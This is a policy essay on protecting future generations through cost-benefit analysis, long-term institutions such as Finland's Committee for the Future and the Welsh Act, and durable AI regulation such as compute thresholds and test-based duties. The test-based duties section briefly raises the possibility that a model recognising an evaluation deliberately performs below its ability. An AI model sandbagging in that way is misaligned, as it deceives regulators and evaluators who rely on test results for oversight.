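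Both arguments support preparing for pandemics, and here Shulman and Thornley don't need to guess about unprecedented events. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and assume that a pandemic this bad has about a 1% chance of happening each year. Reducing that chance by 0.2 percentage points would be worth 0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year.

Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion a year. To pay for themselves in this way, the measures would have to prevent nearly one in five such pandemics. Shulman and Thornley think this "seems easily achievable". That is perhaps optimistic, but they have not counted the benefit of making smaller or much worse outbreaks less likely.

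The philosophical disputes hardly matter here. Most of the people the measures would save are already alive, so the non-identity problem barely arises. Discounting at the British rate for ten years reduces the benefit by only 29%.

The two arguments differ over how far governments should go to protect future generations. John and MacAskill's version could justify building refuges where a few survivors of an extreme pandemic would rebuild civilisation. Such refuges would save few people now alive, so Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens were willing to pay out of moral concern. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

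Shulman and Thornley expect the extra safety from spending more than this to be small, because each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose an engineered virus has a 10% chance of spreading widely and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving the first chance cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but halving the second as well cuts it by only another 0.25.

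### Nuclear waste

The arguments lead to more sharply different conclusions about nuclear waste, some of which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. In an invented example, burying Britain's waste deep underground costs £10 billion more than keeping it in surface stores, but prevents a leak 1,000 years from now that would do £1 trillion of damage. The Treasury's method excludes the leak because it comes after year 125. Even without that limit, discounting at 2.5% a year after year 125 would reduce the £1 trillion to about £11.

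A cost-benefit analysis of the kind Shulman and Thornley recommend could still favour burying the waste if that made it safer from attack or accident in the next few decades. Otherwise, the government should leave the waste where it is unless people in Britain are willing to pay about £145 each for the sake of strangers in the distant future.

The four-premise argument implies that the government should bury radioactive waste or dispose of it in an equally safe way. The second premise is unusually strong in this case because physicists can predict radioactive decay over thousands of years. Even a sufficiency view requires safe disposal, since people with poisoned land and water may be unable to meet their basic needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency accepted a duty of this kind in 2008, when it set radiation limits covering the next million years for a proposed waste site at Yucca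 Mountain in Nevada.

Thompson's concern for later generations' freedom also raises the question of whether to seal the waste in. If it stays retrievable, people could reuse the fuel or treat it with better technology, but they would also have to guard it, and a society in collapse could not. The government could keep the site open for a century and then seal it unless people chose otherwise. Several generations could change the plan, and the waste would end up safe even if later generations forgot about it.

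## Institutions meant to protect long-term interests, and how well they work

Governments have tried four main ways to give long-term interests more weight. Independent central banks and limits on borrowing bind later governments. Commissioners and ombudsmen speak for future people, while foresight units and parliamentary committees inform decisions. A few Japanese towns have tried to change how people deliberate by asking some residents to argue for future generations. Finland's advisory committee has lasted for more than 30 years, but Israel and Hungary soon closed or weakened bodies with stronger powers.

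### Binding later governments

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a policy harder or slower to reverse. The best-known example is an independent central bank, which deals with a form of time inconsistency. A government promises low inflation but is then tempted to allow more than people expected, because surprise inflation briefly raises output.

Suppose the government wants output to be k percentage points above normal, and each point of unexpected inflation raises output by one point. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and a the government's dislike of inflation. The government's loss is:

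(π − πᵉ − k)² + aπ²

Once people have agreed their wages, the government does best by choosing inflation so that π − πᵉ − k + aπ = 0. But people can predict this choice, so they expect the inflation they get. Setting πᵉ equal to π leaves:

π = k / a

If k = 2 and a = 0.5, inflation is 4%, and output stays normal because everyone expects the inflation. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If her a is 2, inflation falls to 1% and average output is no lower. But she may do too little about unemployment after a shock such as a jump in oil prices.

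An official appointed to protect long-term interests can do so only if the government cannot easily overrule her. The Bank of England, for example, has set British interest rates since 1997. The Treasury can still take over in an emergency, but it has to put an order before Parliament, so it cannot do this quietly.

In a 1993 comparison of industrial countries, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. The economist Adam Posen objected that a strong financial sector, which dislikes inflation, might both demand an independent bank and support its decisions. In that case, the bank's legal independence would explain less of the difference in inflation.

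A 2018 review of 30 studies by Friedrich Heinemann and colleagues found that countries with fiscal rules, which limit government borrowing, tended to have smaller deficits. But the rules may not be the cause, because the evidence was weaker in studies that accounted for thrifty governments being more likely to adopt them.

Fiscal rules can also protect one long-term interest at the expense of another. Germany's "debt brake" of 2009 limited the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP a year, whether it borrowed for infrastructure or tax cuts. Critics blamed the rule for worn-out infrastructure. In March 2025, a two-thirds majority in parliament exempted most defence spending and allowed a €500 billion infrastructure fund. The rule had made change slow but not impossible, as a commitment device should, though people who had wanted the infrastructure investment sooner may not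 consider this a success.

Governments have rarely given anyone binding power to protect the interests of future people. One reason is probably that no number measures those interests, whereas anyone can check each month whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target.

### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993, after a severe recession, caused partly by the collapse of the Soviet bloc, caught politicians unprepared. It made the committee permanent in 2000. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020) studied it in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, using parliamentary documents and 14 interviews. The committee has 17 MPs, four clerks and a research budget of about €70,000 a year.

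The main formal task of the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future is to answer a report on the future that the government must produce once each four-year term. The answer can include resolutions, and if the full parliament approves them, the government must report every year on what it has done about them. The resolutions stay in force until the committee drops them, even if an election changes the government. Unlike other Finnish committees, the committee does not handle bills or the budget.

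Many resolutions are so general that several ministries share responsibility for them, which makes them hard to monitor. The committee also tends to finish its answer at the very end of the term, when parliament is busy with other things. It produced 76 publications between 2000 and 2018, on subjects from gene technology to local democracy, but few MPs had time to read them. Only one of the 82 formal statements it issued in those years dealt with legislation.

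The committee may have more influence through its members. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the time of the study had served on it. Of these four, Juha Sipilä pursued policies in office on subjects he had worked on in the committee. Jyrki Katainen said that the committee had significantly affected his later priorities, although he said so at its 25th anniversary celebration. Ambitious politicians with broad interests may be more likely to join, so some of these prime ministers might have had the same priorities without serving on it.

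Koskimaa and Raunio found that nobody had much reason to abolish the committee, because it threatened no party and no other committee. But avoiding contested subjects such as immigration also limits the attention it gets. If it took them on, its members would probably divide into government and opposition, like those of any other committee.

Chile's Senate has a committee on the future that works on bills. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Proactive parliaments* (2025), the committee made sure a law on science policy also set up a council to present long-term national strategies. A committee with this role can create a lasting institution through legislation, but it has to compete with other committees for bills. The founders of the Finnish committee deliberately avoided such disputes.

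### Stronger powers in Israel and Hungary

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. He could demand information from public bodies and give an opinion on bills in most fields except defence and foreign affairs. Knesset committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare the opinion, so he could in effect delay a bill. Near the end of a session, a delay could prevent the bill from passing.

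When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor, and it later repealed the law. Two academics told a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that his considerable powers had ultimately led to the closure of his office (Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, *Fit for the Future?*, 2026). Knesset members also complained about the cost, and a single case cannot show which objection mattered more.

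Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, the next year. He investigated complaints about environmental harm and could obtain documents, enter sites, call on polluters to stop and take part in court cases. These powers gave him more direct influence than Shoham had over what happened outside parliament.

In 2012 Hungary merged its four ombudsmen into one office. The advocate for future generations became a deputy, who could propose investigations and court cases to the chief ombudsman but could no longer start them independently. The governing party, Fidesz, had used its two-thirds majority to write a new constitution and was reorganising many independent bodies, so the change is weak evidence that politicians objected to this ombudsman in particular, but it does show that a strong legal mandate offers little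 protection against a party that can rewrite the constitution.

The same constitution included a duty to preserve natural resources for future generations. In 2018 the Constitutional Court relied on this duty to block a law that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The duty thus remained useful after the ombudsman had lost much of his power, but only because the president, who had the right to refer the law to the court, chose to do so.

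### The Welsh Act of 2015

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act requires ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to set objectives that serve seven national goals, such as a healthier and a more equal Wales, and to take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. They must also follow five "ways of working", which include considering long-term needs and preventing problems.

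A Future Generations Commissioner promotes the Act and advises the bodies it covers. The commissioner's strongest power is a formal review, in which a public body must provide evidence and respond to recommendations but need not follow them. Commissioners had used this power only twice by March 2026. The present commissioner, Derek Walker, told the Senedd committee that his role was the weakest type of commissioner in Wales. An economist told the committee that the office had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion, or about £1 for every £19,000.

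Walker's office also gets this money from the Welsh Government, which he is supposed to hold to account. The office used to save up for reviews, but a change in accounting rules stopped it from keeping reserves.

The Auditor General for Wales examines how public bodies apply the Act. According to Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025), the Act was changing conversations, long-term planning and some daily decisions, but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Most bodies had put their well-being objectives into their main strategies. Others kept them separate, and some had not reviewed them recently. Health bodies had more left to do than most. Two of the four new regional committees had published no objectives by the legal deadline.

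The auditor put most emphasis on prevention. The commissioner had asked the government for a protected, growing budget for it, and the auditor suggested other ways to encourage preventive spending. The government rejected both recommendations, arguing that local bodies should control their own budgets and that preventive spending was hard to separate from the rest. Both points are reasonable, but without protected money, a council that prevents a problem still has to take the money from services that voters notice sooner.

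The Senedd committee found a similar mixture of good practice and slow progress. It collected evidence between May and December 2025 and heard from nearly 350 citizens, few of whom knew much about the Act. Several environmental groups pointed out that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. A law lecturer, Caer Smyth, thought courts could enforce some of the Act's procedural duties, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. But a council that lost such a case could follow the proper procedure and make the same decision again.

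Witnesses disagreed about whether the commissioner needed more power. Supporters of the present arrangement feared that public bodies would cooperate less with a stronger commissioner and do only what the law required. The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges, and that the Senedd eventually take over the commissioner's appointment and funding. The ability to start legal challenges would be a modest increase in power, since a judge would still have to agree. It would not let the commissioner hold up bills, a power that apparently caused trouble in Israel.

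The auditor first called for a review of the Act in 2020 and repeated the call in 2025. The government replied that it would not decide on an evaluation until after the May 2026 election. The Senedd committee wanted the next government to produce draft findings by June 2027. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) asked the new government for an updated response to the commissioner's recommendations by 1 November.

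### The M4 relief road

Supporters of the Act often cite the decision not to build the M4 relief road as its greatest success. The Welsh Government wanted to build 23 kilometres of motorway south of Newport, across the wetlands of the Gwent Levels, and published its draft orders in March 2016. After an inquiry that sat for 83 days, the inspector recommended building the road. Walker's predecessor as commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road in June 2019.

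Drakeford explained his decision in a letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport* (2019). The cabinet had decided not to fund the road because of its cost and other demands on the capital budget. He wrote that he would have rejected it even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage to the wetlands and their wildlife.

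The letter mentions the Act in only one paragraph, where Drakeford concludes that rejecting the road would not breach it. He also lists the government's well-being objectives among the many things he considered. Neither passage shows that the Act required him to reject the road, or even that it influenced him much.

A change of leader is a simpler explanation. BBC News (2019) reported that Drakeford had always been less keen on the road than his predecessor, Carwyn Jones, and that the refusal reversed their party's 2016 manifesto commitment. The Act's duties were in force under both men, so the Act alone cannot explain why the policy changed.

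It may still have helped by giving Howe an official position from which to argue against the road. She described the road as a "short-term, 20th century solution" that did not support the Act's ambitions (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019). A first minister who already had doubts may have found it easier to act on them with her support. Cabinet papers might show whether ministers discussed her argument before they discussed the cost.

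### "Future design" in Japan

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed giving future people a voice in negotiations by asking some living people to play their role, a method he called "future design". In *Future Design* (2019), he recalls his surprise at hearing that the Iroquois in North America already considered decisions from the viewpoint of the seventh generation to come.

Researchers tested the idea at Kochi University of Technology in 2014. They divided 180 students into 60 groups of three and arranged the groups in 12 chains of five. The groups in each chain decided in turn, and each had ten minutes to choose between two payments. The first group in a chain could share ¥3,600, which would reduce both of the next group's options by ¥900, or share ¥2,700 and leave those options unchanged. All the groups would get ¥2,700 if each took the smaller sum, but if each took the larger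 sum, the third group would get only ¥1,800.

In 35 of the groups, one member had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups, although her own payment still came from her group's share. These groups chose the sustainable option 60% of the time, compared with 28% for the 25 groups without such a member.

The speakers seem to have persuaded other group members as well as adding their own votes. At the end of the discussion, 54% of these other members favoured the sustainable option, about twice the share in groups without a speaker. However, 30% of the speakers themselves ended up favouring the larger payment.

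A questionnaire identified students who usually tried to do well by others as well as themselves. Among groups made up entirely of these students, about half chose the sustainable option, with or without a speaker. The speaker made a difference in groups where at least one member did not fit this description. This is encouraging, because a government cannot count on everyone in a meeting being generous.

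The experiment's 60 groups provide less evidence than 60 independent groups would, because they formed only 12 chains and groups could see what earlier groups in their chain had chosen. The students may also have done what they thought their professors wanted. Each gave up only about ¥300, or roughly $3 at the time, for people they could see in the waiting room.

The town of Yahaba in northern Japan made the first practical use of the method in 2015. Some residents discussed the town's future as themselves, others took the role of people living there in 2060, and the two groups then negotiated. In interviews six months later, reported in Japan SPOTLIGHT's *Future Design*, those who had represented the future said they had been able to "grasp the big picture" and reconcile the interests of both generations. The researchers believed that the role had changed how these residents thought. The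 interviews are encouraging, but they do not show whether Yahaba spent its money differently.

Laboratory choices are even weaker evidence about national governments. A student who gave up ¥300 did not have to justify it to voters, a party or an employers' association. If a minister neglects flood defences because voters do not reward spending on them, adding a colleague who speaks for the people of 2060 does not change how those voters will behave. Future design therefore seems better suited to groups that do not face re-election, such as a citizens' panel or a water company's planning staff. A council could test this fairly cheaply by giving several panels the same budget problem and randomly choosing which ones include a speaker for the future.

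### The UN declaration and the EU strategy

In September 2024, members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as part of the broader Pact for the Future, promising to take later generations into account when making policy. The declaration is not legally binding and did not create a new body or budget. In it, members took note of a proposal for a UN special envoy for future generations but did not require the secretary-general to appoint one. The declaration's most concrete result is a meeting to review progress, which the General Assembly is due to hold in its session starting in September 2028.

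In December 2024, the European Commission made one of its members, Glenn Micallef, responsible for "intergenerational fairness", the first time a commissioner had been given that role. He is also responsible for youth, culture and sport. In autumn 2025, the Commission asked a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens for recommendations to inform a strategy it planned for 2026. Such a strategy can guide the Commission's own proposals, but it is not a law and cannot bind national governments. The EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 would be a good place to look for an effect, since it will set spending priorities.

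### How to tell whether an institution works

The Welsh Government's *Wellbeing of Wales Report 2025* made 20 assessments of progress towards national milestones, and half of them showed improvement since 2015, the year the Well-being of Future Generations Act was passed. This before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the Act's effect, because Wales also went through Brexit, the pandemic and high inflation in those years. Some of the milestones would have improved without the Act, and others might have got worse. A comparison with similar parts of England would be more informative, because they experienced most of the same events without the Act.

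In a better-controlled comparison of this kind, *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?*, Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025) measured how much Finnish MPs talked about the future in parliament before, during and after serving on the Committee for the Future, and compared them with other MPs. Membership added roughly one future-focused sentence in every 300, or one in about 45 minutes of speech at an ordinary pace.

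The study followed the same people over time, so a lasting interest in the future cannot explain the result, but an MP who joined just as her interest was growing could still produce a similar pattern. It measured speech, and an MP can talk more about 2050 without voting any differently.

Pieter Vanhuysse's 2013 index gave each of 29 rich countries a single score based on its ecological footprint, child poverty, public debt per child and how far its social spending favoured the old. Israel came near the top, although it had closed its commission for future generations. An index like this can show how a country treats the young and the unborn, but not which institution is responsible.

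Countries that create such institutions may already care more about the future, and this can make a useless institution look effective. Suppose ten countries care a lot about the future and score 70 on an index, while ten others score 50. Eight of the first ten appoint a commissioner, but only two of the others do, and the commissioners achieve nothing. The average score of countries with a commissioner is then:

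(8 × 70 + 2 × 50) / 10 = 66

The average for countries without a commissioner is 54. A researcher who compared these averages would credit the commissioners with a 12-point gain that they did not cause. The comparison can also understate the effect of such bodies, if governments create them because they have neglected the future and want to do better.

Auditors can check whether public bodies have followed a law by looking at their plans, budgets and records. The Welsh auditor could therefore find health boards that had done little about the Act. But he told the Senedd committee that it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to judge whether the Act was value for money. A council can also pass an audit by changing its documents. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned the committee of "future-generations washing", in which bodies use the Act's language but carry on as before.

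Interviews are better at revealing influence that leaves no written record. Howe told the committee that the threat of a formal review had sometimes been enough to make a public body act. A count of completed reviews would not include those cases. But the people who know most about an institution usually have a stake in its reputation. Of the 14 people Koskimaa and Raunio interviewed, 13 were current or former committee members or senior parliamentary officials.

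Wales could get stronger evidence by randomly choosing which councils the commissioner helps first, since the commissioner's small office cannot give intensive help to every public body at once. After three years, auditors who did not know which councils had received help could compare the two groups' spending on prevention.

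## Writing AI rules that last while the technology changes

An AI law meant to protect people in 20 years' time may go out of date before the next election. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could change its course fairly cheaply, but they don't know enough about its harms to decide what to change. By the time the harms are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

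One of his examples was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time smog became a serious problem decades later, whole cities depended on driving.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they can easily reverse and to keep looking for signs that they were wrong, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve this. By that standard, there is more reason to require tests before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers a closed model to customers, because nobody can recall published weights.

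### How quickly an AI rule can go out of date

The EU AI Act fell behind the technology before it was finished. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. The final text predates the widespread use of AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, an assumption that poorly fits an agent that chooses its own steps and tools.

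METR tracks progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour on the older tasks in March 2025.

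At that pace, there would be almost 17 doublings over a five-year parliament, a 100,000-fold increase. Nobody can safely extrapolate that far, but even at seven months per doubling, METR's estimate in early 2025, the increase would be about 380-fold.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for errors in the estimates of how long humans take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those estimates could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The analysis could not rule out one bias that would affect the doubling time, which is that METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

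In its letter to Burnham, AISI also warned about the pace of AI. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that she lay awake over "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments".

### Broad duties

Some laws last because they include little detail about technology. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". That duty has applied to both typewriters and warehouse robots because the details are in regulations and codes, which are easier to change than an Act. Similarly, the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice describes how.

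The disadvantage is that a company cannot tell from the law exactly what it must do. It has to rely on the regulator's guidance, so the regulator needs specialists who can rewrite that guidance as models change and defend it in court. Without them, the regulator may leave outdated guidance in place or accept whatever the companies suggest.

### The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations

Companies can know in advance whether a rule applies to them if it uses a numerical threshold. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as one multiplication). The provider of such a model must meet the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models.

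A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens is just above the threshold:

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

A developer can work this out before training starts, and an inspector needs little expertise to check it against computing records. But the number is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then three years later it is:

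10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

A model with 10 billion weights, trained on about 6 trillion tokens, could then match one that was at the threshold three years earlier, but the presumption would not cover the newer model.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a rate close to a threefold fall a year. The computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. The paper's uncertainty range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which puts the figure after three years between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24. The fall may be faster now that AI does part of the research.

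Developers have meanwhile been training models with more computation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. The threshold can therefore cover many models that are now ordinary while missing small ones with the abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023. Raising it would exclude the ordinary models but miss even more of the capable small ones.

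France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. There is also a safety argument for covering fewer models, because the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With several dozen models above the threshold, the unit had about one person per model.

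The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act. Article 51(3) requires it to do so by a "delegated act" when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Under the text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. In six months, METR's time horizons would roughly triple. So far, deciding to act has been the slower step. The Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026, and the threshold was still 10^25 in the July text.

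The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But noticing such a model requires someone to test models that their developers had no duty to report.

### New York's revenue test

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Accountants can check a developer's revenue, and better algorithms do not make the threshold obsolete. At 3% inflation, $500 million loses about 8% of its value in three years. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would drop by 96% over the same period.

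Revenue is a good guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors but few customers, or a developer that gives its model weights away, could train one of the world's most capable models and still have less than $500 million in revenue. Sparing small companies the cost of yearly audits is reasonable, but there is much less reason to excuse them from reporting a serious incident.

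### Requirements triggered by test results

A law could instead base duties on what a model does in a test. For example, a developer might have to guard a model's weights more closely once the model completes a simulated attack on a company network in one run out of ten. The duty would apply however little the developer had spent on training, and officials could replace the test when it became too easy.

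However, a developer might not know its duties until it had finished training. A model that recognised the test might also perform below its ability. Measurement error would add further doubt. If a 27-hour time horizon were wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the true figure could be from 12 to 62 hours, and nobody could say with confidence whether a duty that started at 40 hours applied.

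Governments would need more contributory expertise for this kind of rule than for any other, because their own staff would have to write new tests, run them and settle disputes about the scores. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended using training compute as a first filter to identify models for closer examination. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would then have to test them, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. This would save evaluators' time, but officials would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch small, capable models.

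### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. A scheduled review makes officials reconsider the rule, but the rule stays in force if nobody acts.

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws can suit newly recognised risks, because legislators have to decide again when they know more. Members who would reject a permanent law may also accept one with a sunset clause. But a useful rule can lapse without legislators deciding that it is no longer needed. American security rules for chemical plants expired in July 2023 after one senator blocked a quick renewal, and inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 high-risk sites.

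A sunset clause has the opposite effect to a commitment device, because the rule ends unless legislators renew it. This is a serious drawback for AI safety rules if voters reward prevention as little as American voters rewarded disaster preparedness. Legislators could avoid most of this problem by making the duty permanent and putting an expiry date only on the details, such as a particular test. They would still need specialists to prepare a replacement before the old test expires.

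The AI Act requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices. In 2026 the EU added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December. The Council of the EU's text mentions the duty to review the list, but a scandal over "nudified" pictures made with the chatbot Grok probably did more to bring about the ban. Parliament was also already amending the Act for other reasons, which helped. For less visible dangers, reviewers need staff who collect incident reports and test results between reviews, or they will have little evidence that anything should change.

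### When it makes sense to wait

A government may do well to delay a rule if it will learn enough to write a better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule written today has a 40% chance of being badly designed, and that a badly designed rule would do 50 units of harm. A year of study would cut that chance to 10%, reducing the expected harm by 0.3 × 50 = 15 units. If a year without a rule would do 10 units of harm, the government should wait.

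But suppose the technology changes so much during the year that most of the study is out of date, and the chance falls only to 35%. Waiting then saves 2.5 and still costs 10. Rapid progress therefore makes waiting for better information harder to justify, although a government may have other reasons to wait.

### The EU's postponed deadlines

The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools that sort job applications, by 16 months to December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI built into products by a year, to August 2028.

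In July 2025, the heads of nearly 50 large European companies asked for a two-year pause, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Six days later, 43 associations wrote to oppose any delay (Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*). The Commission at first declined a general pause, but that November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

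The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Standards give companies a recognised way to comply, for instance by specifying how to measure a hiring tool's accuracy. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) also called the delay urgent because of the missing standards. It represents companies that would benefit from a delay, but many governments had in fact been late in naming their authorities.

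The company heads had asked for relief from the rules on general-purpose models too, but the Commission began enforcing those on schedule in August 2026. This also supports the official reason for the delay, because the EU would probably have postponed both sets of rules if lobbying alone had decided the matter.

Still, the delay has a lasting drawback. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules start, it can generally keep selling the same type afterward without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

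The Commission had proposed starting the rules once the standards were available, with final dates in case they took too long. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. These give companies certainty and remove any incentive to work slowly on the standards, but the original dates were also fixed, and they were postponed. On present evidence, the postponement was mostly a sensible wait that governments and standards bodies had made necessary by working slowly, but a second one would be much harder to defend.

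### Britain's promise of binding rules

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won the election that July, but by December 2026 its government had not introduced a dedicated AI bill. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

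Ministers now say they are waiting to legislate because they want an international agreement first and fear losing access to AI models. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

The fear is reasonable, because AISI depends on developers' consent and a company would lose less by leaving Britain than by leaving the much larger EU market. But in October the government proposed new powers over foreign AI companies in its cybersecurity bill, so it does not seem to think every binding rule would drive them away.

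In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues for keeping the manifesto promise. He proposes enforcing safety principles that most frontier developers have already accepted voluntarily, including tests before release. To keep companies talking openly to AISI, he would separate it from the new regulator and limit what the two could share. He also expects a domestic law to help Britain in international talks by giving it more to trade and better evidence of what works.

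Politicians' own incentives explain the delay better than impatient voters do. Losing models would embarrass the current government immediately, while an accident that the law prevented might have happened under the next one. Companies also have influence without lobbying, because ministers know that companies can withhold their models. Impatient voters are an unlikely cause. Ritchie cites polls in which 78% to 89% of the public supported regulation or a new regulator, though such polls don't show how people would vote if they lost access to a popular model.

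Waiting for an international agreement could still be sensible, since common rules would reach developers that Britain cannot. But unlike the EU's delay, Britain's has no end date. The government could set one by promising to introduce a bill when its G20 presidency ends in late 2027, whatever other countries have agreed by then.
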